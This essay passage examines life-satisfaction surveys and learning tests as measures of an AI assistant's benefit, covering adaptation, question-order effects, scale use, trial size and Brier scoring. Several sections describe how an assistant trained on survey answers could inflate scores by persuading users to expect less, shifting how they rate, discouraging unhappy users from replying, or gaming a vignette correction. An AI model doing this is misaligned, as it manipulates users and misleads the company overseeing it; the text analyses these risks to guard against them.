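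Hedonists can reply that people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and to say whether they would want to leave. Close to half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, because nearly everyone should have left if people cared about reality above all. But it doesn't vindicate hedonism, because about as many chose a real life they knew nothing about.

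The thought experiment also counts against measures of life satisfaction, which hedonism's critics often prefer. A person in the tank would answer 10, and a user whose assistant has convinced her that her dull novel is brilliant might do the same. Every survey question relies on what the person believes about her life, and an assistant can change those beliefs much more easily than it can improve the novel.

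The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with hardship for a long time often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant disappointment would be unbearable. Their contentment is real, but anyone who judged their lives by it would conclude that they needed little help. Philosophers call these reduced wants *adaptive preferences*. Suppose a user hates her badly paid job and rates her life 5. An assistant could help her apply for better jobs, raising her answer to 7 after a year. It could also get her to 7 within a week by persuading her that she is lucky to have any job at all. A system rewarded for life satisfaction would learn to use persuasion, because it is quicker and works for more people.

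One reply is that people do not adapt to everything. In Gallup's worldwide surveys, high average scores on the ladder occur only in high-income countries, which would be surprising if the poor fully adjusted to poverty. But *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* found an average life satisfaction of 6.8 out of 10 among 2,966 people at 19 sites, most of them with estimated money incomes below $1,000 per person a year. At four sites the average was above 8. These people may have learned to expect little, or they may have close communities and a good natural environment that income figures leave out. We can't tell which from their answers alone. Similarly, women report higher life satisfaction than men despite doing worse on many objective measures, according to the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation. They may have adapted, or they may use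 the scale differently.

Another reply to Sen is that it is presumptuous to tell contented people that they are badly off. Helping someone want less also isn't always wrong. A person with an incurable illness may be much better off once she stops comparing her days with the ones she used to have. Unlike her, the underpaid worker could have got a better job. A company would have to measure the worker's options separately, because both people's satisfaction rises in the same way.

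The philosopher Anna Alexandrova questions whether wellbeing is a single construct. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), she argues that what counts as doing well depends on who is asking about whom, and why. A doctor who asks how a patient is doing after surgery wants to know something different from an old friend who asks over dinner. So researchers should develop separate theories and measures for groups such as children or people who care for a sick relative. For a child, doing well now includes developing the abilities she will need later, which a general life satisfaction score doesn't cover.

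The OECD's wellbeing questions are for adults and older adolescents, and it is preparing separate recommendations for children. It also warns that surveys of minority communities can give too much weight to individual achievement and too little to things such as spirituality or a connection to land. *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being* (Smith, Frieling and colleagues) reviews the concern that the research behind the standard questions relied too heavily on people in wealthier countries.

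If each context uses a different construct, nobody can say whether a tutoring app does more good than a budgeting app. A company could still make comparisons within one product, which are the ones it mostly makes. A bigger danger is that the company will pick whichever construct makes its product look good. It can reduce that danger by choosing the construct and the questions before it sees any results.

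### How stable the answers are

In *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2008) interviewed 229 women twice, on Thursdays two weeks apart. The women's two life satisfaction answers correlated at 0.59. Their *net affect*, the time-weighted balance of positive and negative feelings in a diary, correlated at 0.64.

If the women's lives had not changed in the two weeks, the reliability of the life satisfaction question would be 0.59, and 41% of the variation between people's answers would be random error. Some of their lives presumably did change, so the true reliability is probably a little higher. Surprisingly, the diary did at least as well, even though it covered a different day each time and days vary more than a whole life should in two weeks. People apparently work out an opinion of their lives when asked, rather than reporting a settled one.

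The noise matters most when a company wants to know about one person. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of 0.59, the random part has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a user whose score drops from 7 to 6 may be worse off or may just have answered differently. In the average of 10,000 users, the same noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.013 points. These questions can therefore describe groups well, but one answer is nearly useless for tailoring an assistant to an individual.

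### Whether the answers predict what people do

Stable answers could still be meaningless. To test this, Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, examined whether people act on the feelings they report. They used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia that asked people how satisfied they were with their home, partner, job or health. They then checked who had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital by the following year.

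Less satisfied people were more likely to leave, and the relationship was nearly linear. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that workers who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. The same person was also more likely to leave when less satisfied than usual, which rules out the explanation that some people are simply both gloomy and restless.

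Kaiser and Oswald also compared the single satisfaction number with a set of economic and social facts, including income, education, marital status and number of children. The satisfaction number predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, though most margins were small. For moving house in Germany, the model with the satisfaction number explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the economic and social facts explained 8.9%. Both models also included each person's usual tendency to move, so neither figure shows what its own variables contributed. The largest relative gap was for changing jobs in Britain, at 4.4% against 2.0%. For hospital visits, the economic and social facts predicted slightly better in two of the three countries.

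This is good evidence that the numbers mean something, since people seem to know when they are unhappy with a job and can express it on a scale. It is weaker evidence for life satisfaction as an objective. Kaiser and Oswald tested satisfaction with particular parts of life, where there is something specific to leave, and there is no comparable way to leave one's life as a whole short of suicide. (An earlier study, which Scientific American also mentions, did find a higher risk of suicide over 20 years among people who rated their lives lower.)

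### The question before the question

The 2008 financial crisis let researchers see how wellbeing surveys respond to a large shock. Gallup was interviewing about 1,000 Americans a day, and its ladder scores fell during 2008. By the spring of 2009 they had apparently more than recovered, although unemployment was still rising. The largest jump of the period came on April 6, 2009, but nothing that happened that day could explain it.

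In *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, Deaton (2011) traced the jump to the questionnaire. Gallup had been asking about politics immediately before the ladder question. From January 6, 2009, it asked the political questions of only a random half of each night's sample. Thinking about politicians led people in that half to rate their own lives about 0.6 of a step lower on the ladder than the others did. On April 6, Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal life, and the difference shrank to less than 0.1.

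The political questions lowered the average by as much as would be expected if about three quarters of the population lost their jobs. About sixteen questions later, people who had heard them were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. Reports of smiling, enjoyment and happiness on the previous day did not differ significantly between the two groups, though reports of stress did. Earlier questions may have less influence on answers about specific recent feelings, since people can remember whether they laughed yesterday, but the questions about feelings also came later in the interview, when the effect may have weakened.

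The OECD now advises survey designers to put wellbeing questions near the start, straight after neutral questions such as age, and never after questions about income, politics or anything that hints at social rank. The survey method also affects the answers. People report higher wellbeing by telephone than in person, and probably somewhat lower wellbeing online.

Giving both groups in a randomised trial the same questionnaire avoids this problem only if what comes before it is also the same. When the survey appears at the end of a conversation with an assistant, the conversation can affect the answers as Gallup's political questions did. If one version of the assistant finishes by praising the user's plans and another by listing her debts, their users could give different answers about equally good lives. Sending the survey on a different day, outside the app, would reduce the problem. So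 would a neutral question in between, although Gallup's buffer question did not remove the effect completely.

The OECD selects its questions for their statistical quality, brevity, relevance to policy and consistency with earlier surveys. Its core set takes about a minute to answer and contains the life satisfaction question, a question on whether the things people do are worthwhile, and one on pain over the past week. If a survey has room for only one question, the OECD recommends life satisfaction. By 2023, close to 90% of its member countries were collecting it in nationally representative household surveys. These choices are sensible for monitoring a country, but none of the selection criteria covers whether answers stay reliable when someone is trying to raise them.

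### Getting used to things

People's answers also tend to drift back after their circumstances change. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener, Georgellis and Lucas (2008) followed people in a long-running German survey through major events. On average, life satisfaction changed most around the time of a marriage, a divorce or the death of a spouse, then returned towards its earlier level, and the data were consistent with complete adaptation to all three. But men, at least, showed little sign of adapting to unemployment.

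Feelings can recover when circumstances do not. Worry and stress in the Gallup data rose sharply in 2008 and peaked around the time the stock market reached its lowest point. By mid-2010 they were close to their old levels, although jobs, incomes and house prices had not recovered.

Because people adapt, a company's results depend heavily on when it runs the survey. If an assistant helps someone get married, a survey six months later will show a large benefit and a survey five years later may show none. The later answer isn't necessarily more accurate. The person may feel no better than when they were single but still be living the life they wanted, which matters on the preference view but not to a hedonist. They may also have raised their standards, so that a 7 now describes a better life than it used to. A system that optimised life satisfaction over long periods would learn to favour whatever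 people don't get used to, which includes finding work for the unemployed but also anything that keeps people's expectations low.

### Does money buy happiness?

Research on income shows how much results can depend on the question asked. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* recounts Kahneman and Deaton's 2010 analysis of Gallup's American data. They found that people with higher incomes rated their lives better on the ladder, even at the top of the income range, but that daily emotional wellbeing rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year.

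In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported instead that happiness rose with income without levelling off. He had used a phone app to ask people at random moments how they felt. The relationship was roughly *log-linear*, which means that every doubling of income goes with the same increase in happiness. On such a curve, an extra $1,000 goes with an increase in happiness about ten times as large for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000. His participants had chosen to use the app, so they may not have been typical.

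In 2023, Killingsworth and Kahneman published a joint paper with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, which concluded that both findings could be right. On average, happiness rose with the logarithm of income, but among the unhappiest 20% it stopped rising at about $100,000. The original plateau may have appeared because Kahneman and Deaton used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, which capture little of the difference between people who are already fairly happy and those who are happier still.

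*The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) questions the reconciliation. Killingsworth and his co-authors took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 paper, adjusted for inflation, rather than estimating it from the new data. They split the data there and fitted a separate line on each side, and the two lines don't have to meet. Among the unhappiest 15%, happiness appears to jump at $100,000, which makes little sense if money is ceasing to help at that point. Arslan's criticism of the threshold is persuasive, but it leaves open whether extra money does less for unhappy people in some more gradual way.

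Other studies also disagree about how income relates to emotional wellbeing. Researchers using American time-use diaries found no relationship between income and daily happiness. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that emotional wellbeing was higher in richer countries and rose as countries got richer. It used several questions with graded answers, and suggests that cruder measures may explain some of the weak results in earlier studies.

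An assistant's advice about the same job offer can depend on which measure of wellbeing it optimises and which findings it relies on. Suppose an American earning $110,000 asks whether to accept a job that pays $150,000 but adds an hour to her commute. An assistant built to raise emotional wellbeing, relying on the 2010 findings, would advise against the job, because the extra money would add nothing and the commute would be unpleasant. If the objective were the ladder, the money would count in favour of the job and might well outweigh the commute. On Killingsworth's momentary ratings, the raise would be associated with a little under half of the gain that accompanies a doubling of income. Based on the joint paper's findings, the advice would depend on whether she is among the unhappiest fifth.

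All four versions of the assistant would also make a causal mistake. These studies compare people with different incomes, who also differ in health, education and much else. Even if people earning $150,000 are happier than people earning $110,000, taking the job would not necessarily make her as happy as they are.

### How many people a company would have to ask

Most products probably change people's lives only a little, so their effects are hard to detect even with the right question asked at the right time. Deaton warns that even large economic shocks can be expected to have small, hard-to-detect effects on average wellbeing. The Gallup figures imply that losing a job lowers a person's ladder score by roughly 0.8 steps. If unemployment rises from 5% to 10%, the direct effect on the average is only 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04 steps, because 95% of people have not lost a job. An assistant that raised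 its users' average life satisfaction by 0.05 points would therefore have achieved a lot.

To detect a gain that small, the company needs a large trial. Write σ for the standard deviation of the answers, δ for the true gain and *n* for the number of people in each arm of the trial, meaning each group that gets one version. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2σ²/*n*). By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The gain must then be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are needed to pass the significance test and 0.84 to pass it four times out of five. Solving for *n* gives a well-known rule of thumb:

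*n* ≈ 16σ²/δ²

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a gain of 0.05 points takes 16 × 2²/0.05², or about 25,600 people per arm. Because the gain is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed. A gain of 0.2 points needs 1,600 per arm, while a gain of 0.02 needs 160,000. The OECD's advice to survey at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000, is meant for describing a population. With 2,000 people in each arm, a company could reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 points or more.

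Those figures are for completed surveys, and most people don't answer surveys. Benjamin and colleagues report a response rate of 17% for the British government's wellbeing survey in early 2023. At that rate, the company would have to invite about 150,000 users per arm. If one version made unhappy users less willing to reply, the averages would be misleading however many people the company invited.

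The company would need fewer people if it also surveyed them before the trial and adjusted for their earlier answers. With Krueger and Schkade's correlation of 0.59, the adjustment removes about 35% of the variance (0.59 squared), which reduces the required sample to about 16,700 people per arm. The reduction would be smaller in a year-long trial, because answers given further apart in time are less alike.

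An average gain as small as 0.05 points could mean that one user in twenty gained a whole point. Across 100 million users, it would amount to five million points of life satisfaction for as long as it lasted. The largest AI companies have enough users to run such trials, so they could use life satisfaction to compare a few major versions each year, but not to grade individual answers. Preference-based training requires a judgement on each of many thousands of answers, and a single answer will rarely change a person's life satisfaction enough to stand out from the ordinary fluctuations in her survey responses.

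## Whether survey answers can be compared and added up

Suppose a company runs a large trial, and users of version B average 7.05 for life satisfaction while users of version A average 7.00. To conclude that B leaves people better off, the company has to treat the answers as amounts it can add and divide, like kilograms, even though nobody has told the users how satisfied a person must be to answer 7.

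Three assumptions lie behind an average of survey answers, and each can fail without the others:

- *People use the scale alike.* Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, compares respondents to two teachers who agree about every piece of work, although one gives higher marks. One user's 7 and another's 8 might likewise describe equally good lives.
- *Each person's use of the scale is stable.* If a user's idea of a 7 changes between January and June, her answer can change when her satisfaction has not.
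- *The steps are equal.* Moving from 3 to 4 has to be as large an improvement as moving from 8 to 9.

A ranking of countries depends heavily on the first assumption, and a study that follows the same people for years depends on the second. Some policy analysts count benefits in *WELLBYs*, where one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. They need all three assumptions because they treat a point as worth the same regardless of who gains it, when they gain it and where on the scale that person starts.

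### How unequal steps can reverse a result

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that stretching or compressing parts of the scale can reverse almost any finding based on happiness surveys. Suppose everyone in group A answers 6, while half of group B answer 4 and the other half answer 9. If the steps on the scale are equal, B has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. But people who answer 9 may be only a little more satisfied than people who answer 6. If that gap is worth one point instead of three, the 9s count as 7s and B's average falls to 5.5, below A's, even though the order of the answers hasn't changed.

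The ranking of A and B can reverse because it depends on the size of each step on the scale. A group's average is the share of people who answer at least 1 multiplied by the size of that step, plus the same product for each further step up to 10. Everyone in A reaches 5 and 6 but only half of B does, which puts A ahead by half the size of each of those two steps. Half of B reaches 7, 8 and 9 and nobody in A does, which puts B ahead by half the size of each of those three. B has the higher average when all the steps are equal, but A does if the upper three steps add up to less than the lower two.

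Stretching the gaps between answers cannot reverse the ranking if one group is ahead or level at every point on the scale. If half of B had answered 6 and half 9, B would lead however large the gaps were. A company can check this in its own trial by comparing, for each answer from 1 to 10, the share of each version's users who gave at least that answer. If version B leads at some points and trails at others, the company has to work out how uneven the gaps would need to be to change the winner.

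Bond and Lang also pointed out that people who all answer 6 may differ in how satisfied they are, and this check can't detect such differences. In principle, these differences could reverse a result even if people used the scale evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked people to rate their life satisfaction on both a whole-number scale and a continuous one. The results were nearly identical, so this problem is probably minor in practice.

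### How unequal the steps are

Kaiser and Lepinteur's main contribution is a way to say how much stretching a reversal requires. They take the gaps between neighbouring answers, rescale them so that they add up to 1, and calculate

C = SD(gaps) / maximum possible SD(gaps)

where SD is the standard deviation. They call C the *cost* of departing from equal steps. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten gaps. If all are equal, each is 0.1 and C is 0. If a single gap takes up the whole range, so that every answer below it means the same thing and so does every answer above it, C is 1. A squeeze between 2 and 3 counts as much as the same squeeze between 8 and 9, because C measures how uneven the steps are and ignores where the unevenness lies.

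In the example above, counting the stretch from 6 to 9 as one unit gives a C of about 0.13. A much smaller change would make the two groups equal. If the average step is worth 1, the steps from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6 need to be worth about 1.22 each, and the three steps from 6 to 9 about 0.82 each, which gives a C of only 0.05.

Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 549 people in Britain and 578 in the United States in April 2026 to find out how people space the numbers in practice. Each person answered a life satisfaction question and then saw a line with a slider for each possible answer. The two end sliders were fixed, and the others started in random positions. Respondents were asked to arrange the sliders so that the distances between them matched what the numbers had meant to them when they answered. They had to pass a comprehension check and spend at least a minute on the task.

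C averaged 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the checks, after corrections for those who had not bothered to move the sliders far enough and those who had meant to space them evenly. About 36% said they had wanted exactly equal steps, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5. Education and ethnicity made a small difference, but personal characteristics together explained less than 6% of the variation.

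Other methods gave similar or lower figures. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which showed how much actual height separated a 6 from a 7. C was about 0.14 for height, and the same exercise with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. In a separate British survey that asked people how large each gap felt, C was 0.12.

Sliders left in their random starting positions would give an average C of about 0.3, so a value of 0.17 means the typical respondent is some way from perfectly even spacing. The reversal in the example needs less unevenness than that, but it also needs people to squeeze the same part of the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that individual differences in spacing were mostly idiosyncratic, and people who squeeze the top of the scale partly cancel out those who squeeze the bottom in an average. C also can't be negative,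 so random error in placing the sliders tends to push it up. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.20 as a rough upper bound on the average, which seems reasonable.

### What happens to published findings

Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested how often steps this uneven would have changed the conclusions of real studies. They searched 30 leading economics journals for papers published between January 2010 and May 2025 that tried to explain individuals' life satisfaction or a similar measure. They could reproduce 73 of the 97 eligible papers. Those 73 contained 1,610 regressions and 28,522 estimated effects. For each effect, they looked for the most even set of steps that would reverse its sign.

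| What changes | With any steps that keep the order of answers | With plausible steps (C up to 0.15–0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of an effect, among all estimates | About 60% | About 25% |
| A significant main result becomes insignificant | 24% | 15% |
| An insignificant main result becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

The figure of 25% is less alarming than it looks because 81% of the estimates concern background variables that the papers adjusted for but did not report. Many of these effects are close to zero, so a small change can reverse their sign. Plausible steps reversed almost none of the results that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. These results matter more to a company, which would seldom act on an effect it couldn't tell from zero.

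About 85% of the main results that were only just significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, lost their significance under plausible steps. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if there were no real one.) Of the results with p-values below 0.001, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level with any steps. Results from natural experiments and randomised trials were also harder to reverse than others.

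A company with millions of users can't rule out a reversal just by collecting enough answers to make its p-values tiny. Among results with the same ratio of effect to standard error, those from larger samples were slightly easier to reverse. More data can make a very small difference significant, but they can't change where on the scale the answers differ. If version B moves some users from 8 to 9 and others from 5 to 4, surveying ten times as many people won't show whether the first change outweighs the second.

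The size of an effect is less certain than its sign. Economists often divide the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction by the effect of income to estimate how much extra income would make up for having no job. Kaiser and Lepinteur illustrate this uncertainty with over 1.2 million answers to Gallup's ladder question. If the steps of the ladder are equal, someone on $54,000 a year would need about $226,000 a year in compensation. With a C of 0.20, the figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000.

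The range was much wider in nine published studies that included both unemployment and income. Under plausible steps, the average ratio of the effect of unemployment to that of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income ran from about 2 to about 5. Taken literally, this means income would have to be about 7 times higher to make up for unemployment at a ratio of 2, and about 150 times higher at a ratio of 5. A company can therefore have some confidence in a finding that an assistant raised satisfaction, but much less in a claim about how much money the gain was worth.

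Survey measures of trust and attitudes to risk have the same problem. Among papers in the top five economics journals, Kaiser and Lepinteur could reverse 41% of the estimates for wellbeing, 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust if they allowed steps of any size between answers. An economist who rejects wellbeing surveys because of Bond and Lang's argument would also have to reject the results on risk and trust.

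### Whether one person's 7 is another's

Even with equal steps, people might use different parts of the scale, but there is a reason to expect them not to differ too much. The philosopher Paul Grice described people in conversation as cooperating to make themselves understood. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who need to coordinate but can't talk to each other often pick the most obvious option, because each expects the others to pick it. Someone answering on a scale from 0 to 10 may likewise try to use it as other people would. The obvious way is to make the steps equal and let 10 stand for the happiest that anyone can actually be. If most people do this, their answers will be roughly comparable even though they never agreed on how to use the scale.

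This argument explains why so many people in the slider study wanted equal steps. It is less persuasive about the ends of the scale, because people have different ideas of the best that anyone can be. In a study Fabian describes, people who rated their health relative to "perfect health" seemed to have in mind something between the perfect health of a 20-year-old and that of a person their own age. If so, a 10 would mean something different to an 80-year-old than to a 40-year-old.

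Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured such differences directly using *calibration questions*. These ask everyone to rate the same thing, so apart from random error, differences in the ratings reflect how people use the scale. Some were visual, such as how dark a grey circle is or how curvy a line is. Others were *vignettes*, short descriptions of a situation. One set described different levels of memory, and respondents rated how good their memory would be in each case.

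The survey ran in 2022 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents answered 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about their own wellbeing, all on a slider from 0 to 100. Benjamin and colleagues kept the 3,358 of 5,970 people who answered the main demographic questions and passed strict quality checks.

They describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. The *shifter* is how much higher or lower than average the person rates things in general. The *stretcher* is how widely they spread their ratings. Leaving out random error, a person's rating is

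rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common rating − 60)

where the common rating is what the whole sample would give on average for the same thing, and 60 is roughly the point around which people's scales expand or contract. Take a life that the sample would rate 80. Someone with a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 0.6 gives it 72, and someone with a stretcher of 1.4 gives it 88. A person with an ordinary stretcher of 1 and a shifter of 8 also gives it 88.

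Differences of this size were common. The shifter, a person's tendency to answer high or low, had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The stretcher, how far a person spreads their answers, was between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95% of people. When people answered the same calibration questions again about seven weeks later, roughly 55% of the variation in the shifter and 89% of the variation in the stretcher had persisted.

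When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for random error and for differences in how people use the response scale, the variance of wellbeing fell by more than half. Much of the apparent inequality in happiness therefore comes from measurement. About four fifths of the reduction came from removing random error, so differences in scale use accounted for little more than a tenth of the original variance. The estimate of random error is rough, because it assumes that people answer questions about their lives as accurately as they answer calibration questions.

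The adjustment hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with income, marriage, employment and other characteristics, though it changed several results for anxiety. Different groups used the scale in similar ways near 70, the average rating for life satisfaction, but differed more near 55, the average for freedom from anxiety. Comparing life satisfaction between groups is therefore safer than the large individual differences in scale use might suggest, at least in this sample.

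The two types of calibration question have opposite weaknesses. A circle looks much the same to everyone, but rating its darkness has little to do with rating a life. People's average ratings of the visual questions correlated at only 0.12 with their average ratings of their own wellbeing. The correlation for the vignettes was 0.39, perhaps because people use the scale similarly for vignettes and for their own lives. People may also fill in missing details from their own lives, so that a contented person imagines a more pleasant situation. Benjamin and colleagues had told respondents to imagine the rest of their lives unchanged. When they dropped this instruction in a follow-up survey and asked about other people's lives instead, the correlations were almost the same.

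They estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use apply to all kinds of question, which is the part that a mixture of circles and vignettes can correct. As a check, they asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and to give it in feet and inches. The adjustment raised the standardised relationship between the two from 0.49 to 0.85. Some of that improvement comes from removing random error, but the result suggests the method works. It still needs testing on a more representative sample. The Unjournal, which publicly reviewed the paper in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), describes it as an interim version and plans a follow-up once a revised one is out.

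### When a person's own scale moves

*Scale norming* happens when the points on a person's scale change meaning between surveys. Fabian illustrates it with a lottery that New Zealand uses to give visas to people from Tonga. Winners who move usually earn considerably more. Two to five years later, researchers asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from the poorest people to the rich. The migrants placed themselves no higher than those who had stayed in Tonga. But when asked where they had stood before they left, they placed their old selves 0.75 steps lower on average.

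The migrants evidently thought they had become richer, but a survey that asked only for their current step would not have shown it. The same could happen with life satisfaction. Someone who answers 8 and then sees her life improve may answer 8 again, because she has discovered how much better life can be or wants to leave room for more improvement. In two surveys of his own, with 278 and 1,050 people, Fabian found that people could say their lives were getting better while giving the same answer from one year to the next.

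Scale norming is easy to confuse with adaptation. Suppose a man burns his arm and is embarrassed by the scar. His reported satisfaction falls from 7 to 3, then returns to 7. If he has stopped minding the scar, this is adaptation, and his answers are accurate. If he minds it as much as ever but now answers 7 when he feels the way he did at 3, this is scale norming. His answers would be the same in both cases, so some of the recovery that researchers find after divorce or bereavement may be a change in how people use the scale.

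Nobody knows how common scale norming is, and some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In an early German survey, people rated how satisfied they had been a year before, and these ratings correlated at only 0.5 with the ones they had given at the time. Fabian suggests that they may have changed how they used the scale. But the life satisfaction answers in Krueger and Schkade's study correlated at just 0.59 over two weeks, so random error could explain most of the mismatch without any change of scale or failure of memory. The Tongan ladder is better evidence, although the question was about wealth, and the migrants may simply have started comparing themselves with richer neighbours.

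When a company compares two versions of a product over a few months, slow changes in how people use the survey scale matter little as long as they affect both groups equally. A bigger danger is that one version changes how its users use the scale.

### Raising the answer without improving the life

A system trained on survey answers will favour anything that raises them, including changes in how people answer. The largest realistic gain from an assistant is perhaps 0.05 points of life satisfaction. Gallup's political questions moved the average by about 0.6 points, and moving to New Zealand seems to have changed how the Tongans rated their old position by about 0.75, both more than ten times as much. An assistant that changed how people answer by even a tenth as much as either of these would look like a great success.

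One way to do this is to change whom users compare themselves with. An assistant that persuades an underpaid worker that she is lucky to have any job could raise her answer in two ways, and her answer alone can't show which has happened. She may feel more satisfied, in which case a hedonist would count at least some of the gain. Or she may feel as she did before but have changed her idea of what deserves a 7, in which case nobody should count the higher score as a gain.

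Changing who replies can also raise the average. Suppose that half of a company's users would answer 8 and half would answer 4, and that a fifth of each group reply to the survey. The average is 6. If a new version annoys the unhappy users enough that only a tenth of them reply, the average rises to 6.67, even though every user would still give the same answer as before.

People may also give the answer they think somebody wants. Some car salespeople tell customers that anything less than full marks counts as a failure. Most customers are happy to help, so they give full marks for ordinary service. This fits Grice's account of cooperation well, since the customer has learned that 10 means "nothing went wrong" and uses it that way. Customers then have no way to report that something went unusually well.

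An assistant can influence its users' survey answers more easily than a car salesperson can, because it may talk to them every day. It can do so without asking for a good score. A user who thinks of it as a friend may not want to report that her life is going badly after months of its help, especially if she believes the company will use the survey to decide whether to keep that version. The more openly a company judges its product by life satisfaction, the more likely users are to treat a question about their lives as a question about the assistant.

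### What a randomised trial can fix

*Causal identification with subjective outcomes* (Goff, 2022) explains why random assignment solves part of the problem. If rich people report higher satisfaction than poor people, they may be happier or may answer more generously. Comparing lottery winners with people who played and lost is much more informative, because chance gives both groups a similar mix of generous and strict respondents. The same is true when a company randomly assigns users to versions of an assistant. One user's 7 doesn't have to mean the same as another's, provided that each person's way of answering doesn't depend on which version they get.

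Random assignment doesn't ensure that both groups use the scale the same way, so a version that makes people more generous with their scores can score higher without improving anyone's life. It also can't make the steps on the scale equal or ensure that the same kinds of people reply from both groups. Because of this last problem, the company has to survey everyone it assigned, including those who stopped using the product, and compare how many in each group replied.

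The average can mislead even if nobody's way of answering changes. Suppose that version B raises the true satisfaction of half its users by 2 points and lowers that of the other half by 1, so the average gain is 0.5. The users who gain have a stretcher of 0.6, so they report a rise of only 1.2, while those who lose have a stretcher of 1.4 and report a fall of 1.4. The average answer drops by 0.1, and the company rejects a version that did more good than harm. Goff shows that this can't happen if a version affects everyone in the same direction, assuming that people never give a lower answer because they have become happier. Companies should therefore look for groups of users whose answers moved in opposite directions before they trust the average.

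Benjamin and colleagues suggest measuring scale use within experiments. In an assistant trial, the company could ask both groups to rate the same vignettes and circles after using the product. Suppose version A leads by 0.3 points on life satisfaction, but its users also rate the vignettes 0.2 points higher. More generous scoring may explain most of A's lead, leaving only about 0.1 points as a possible improvement in people's lives. If both groups rate the vignettes the same, the company can be more confident that the lead is real, although users may still be adjusting their answers about their own lives to please the company.

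This correction is much safer for choosing between versions than for training. If the company rewarded an assistant for life satisfaction minus the average vignette rating, the assistant could raise its reward by getting users to rate the people in the vignettes lower. For example, it might encourage users to think that anyone with an ordinary memory or neighbourhood is badly off. Ratings of grey circles would be harder to influence, but they would miss any change in scale use specific to judgements about people's lives.

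## Measuring what people know and have learned

Knowledge is easier to measure than life satisfaction in that a question about percentages or leases usually has a right answer, while a person's rating of her own life can't be marked wrong. A good mood also does little to help someone who doesn't know the answer. The meaning of a test score still depends on when the person takes the test, how much help she has, and whether her teacher knew the questions in advance.

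### What a test can measure

Suppose version B of the assistant teaches the nurse to find a café's break-even point. If rent and wages come to £6,000 a month and each coffee sells for £2 more than its ingredients cost, the café has to sell 3,000 coffees a month, or about 100 a day. The company could check what she gained in several ways:

- *Performance* is how well she does while practising, perhaps with hints on the screen. The app records it automatically.
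- *Retention* is what she can still do after a delay. The company could send her a similar problem with new numbers a month later and ask her to solve it without help.
- *Transfer* is whether she can use the idea on a problem that looks different, such as how many members a gym needs, or whether to accept a lower rent in return for a share of sales. These questions are harder to write, because a problem that is new to one person may be familiar to another.
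- *Calibrated belief* is whether she believes true things with about the right confidence. She may calculate the break-even point perfectly and still be far too sure that the café will reach it.

A good score alone doesn't show that an AI assistant taught the user anything, so a company also needs a test beforehand and a comparison group. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested undergraduates before and after they spent up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic. Students without AI improved from 31% to 56%. Without this comparison group, it would have been easy to credit the AI with all the improvement among the students who used it.

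### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the nurse says there is a 70% chance that the café will still be open in three years. Whatever happens, she won't have been simply right or wrong. One way to score her is the *Brier score*, named after an American meteorologist:

penalty = (*p* − *x*)²

Here *p* is the probability she states, and *x* is 1 if the café is open and 0 if it has closed. Her penalty is 0.09 (0.3²) if it is open and 0.49 (0.7²) if it has closed.

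The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that she can expect the lowest penalty by stating what she really believes. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90% to sound confident, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. In general, if she believes *q* and says *p*, she expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

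The first part comes from her uncertainty, and she can't reduce it by changing her answer. The second is the added penalty for reporting a probability other than the one she believes. A more obvious rule, which sets the penalty to the plain distance between *p* and *x*, would encourage exaggeration. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% under that rule gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives only 0.30.

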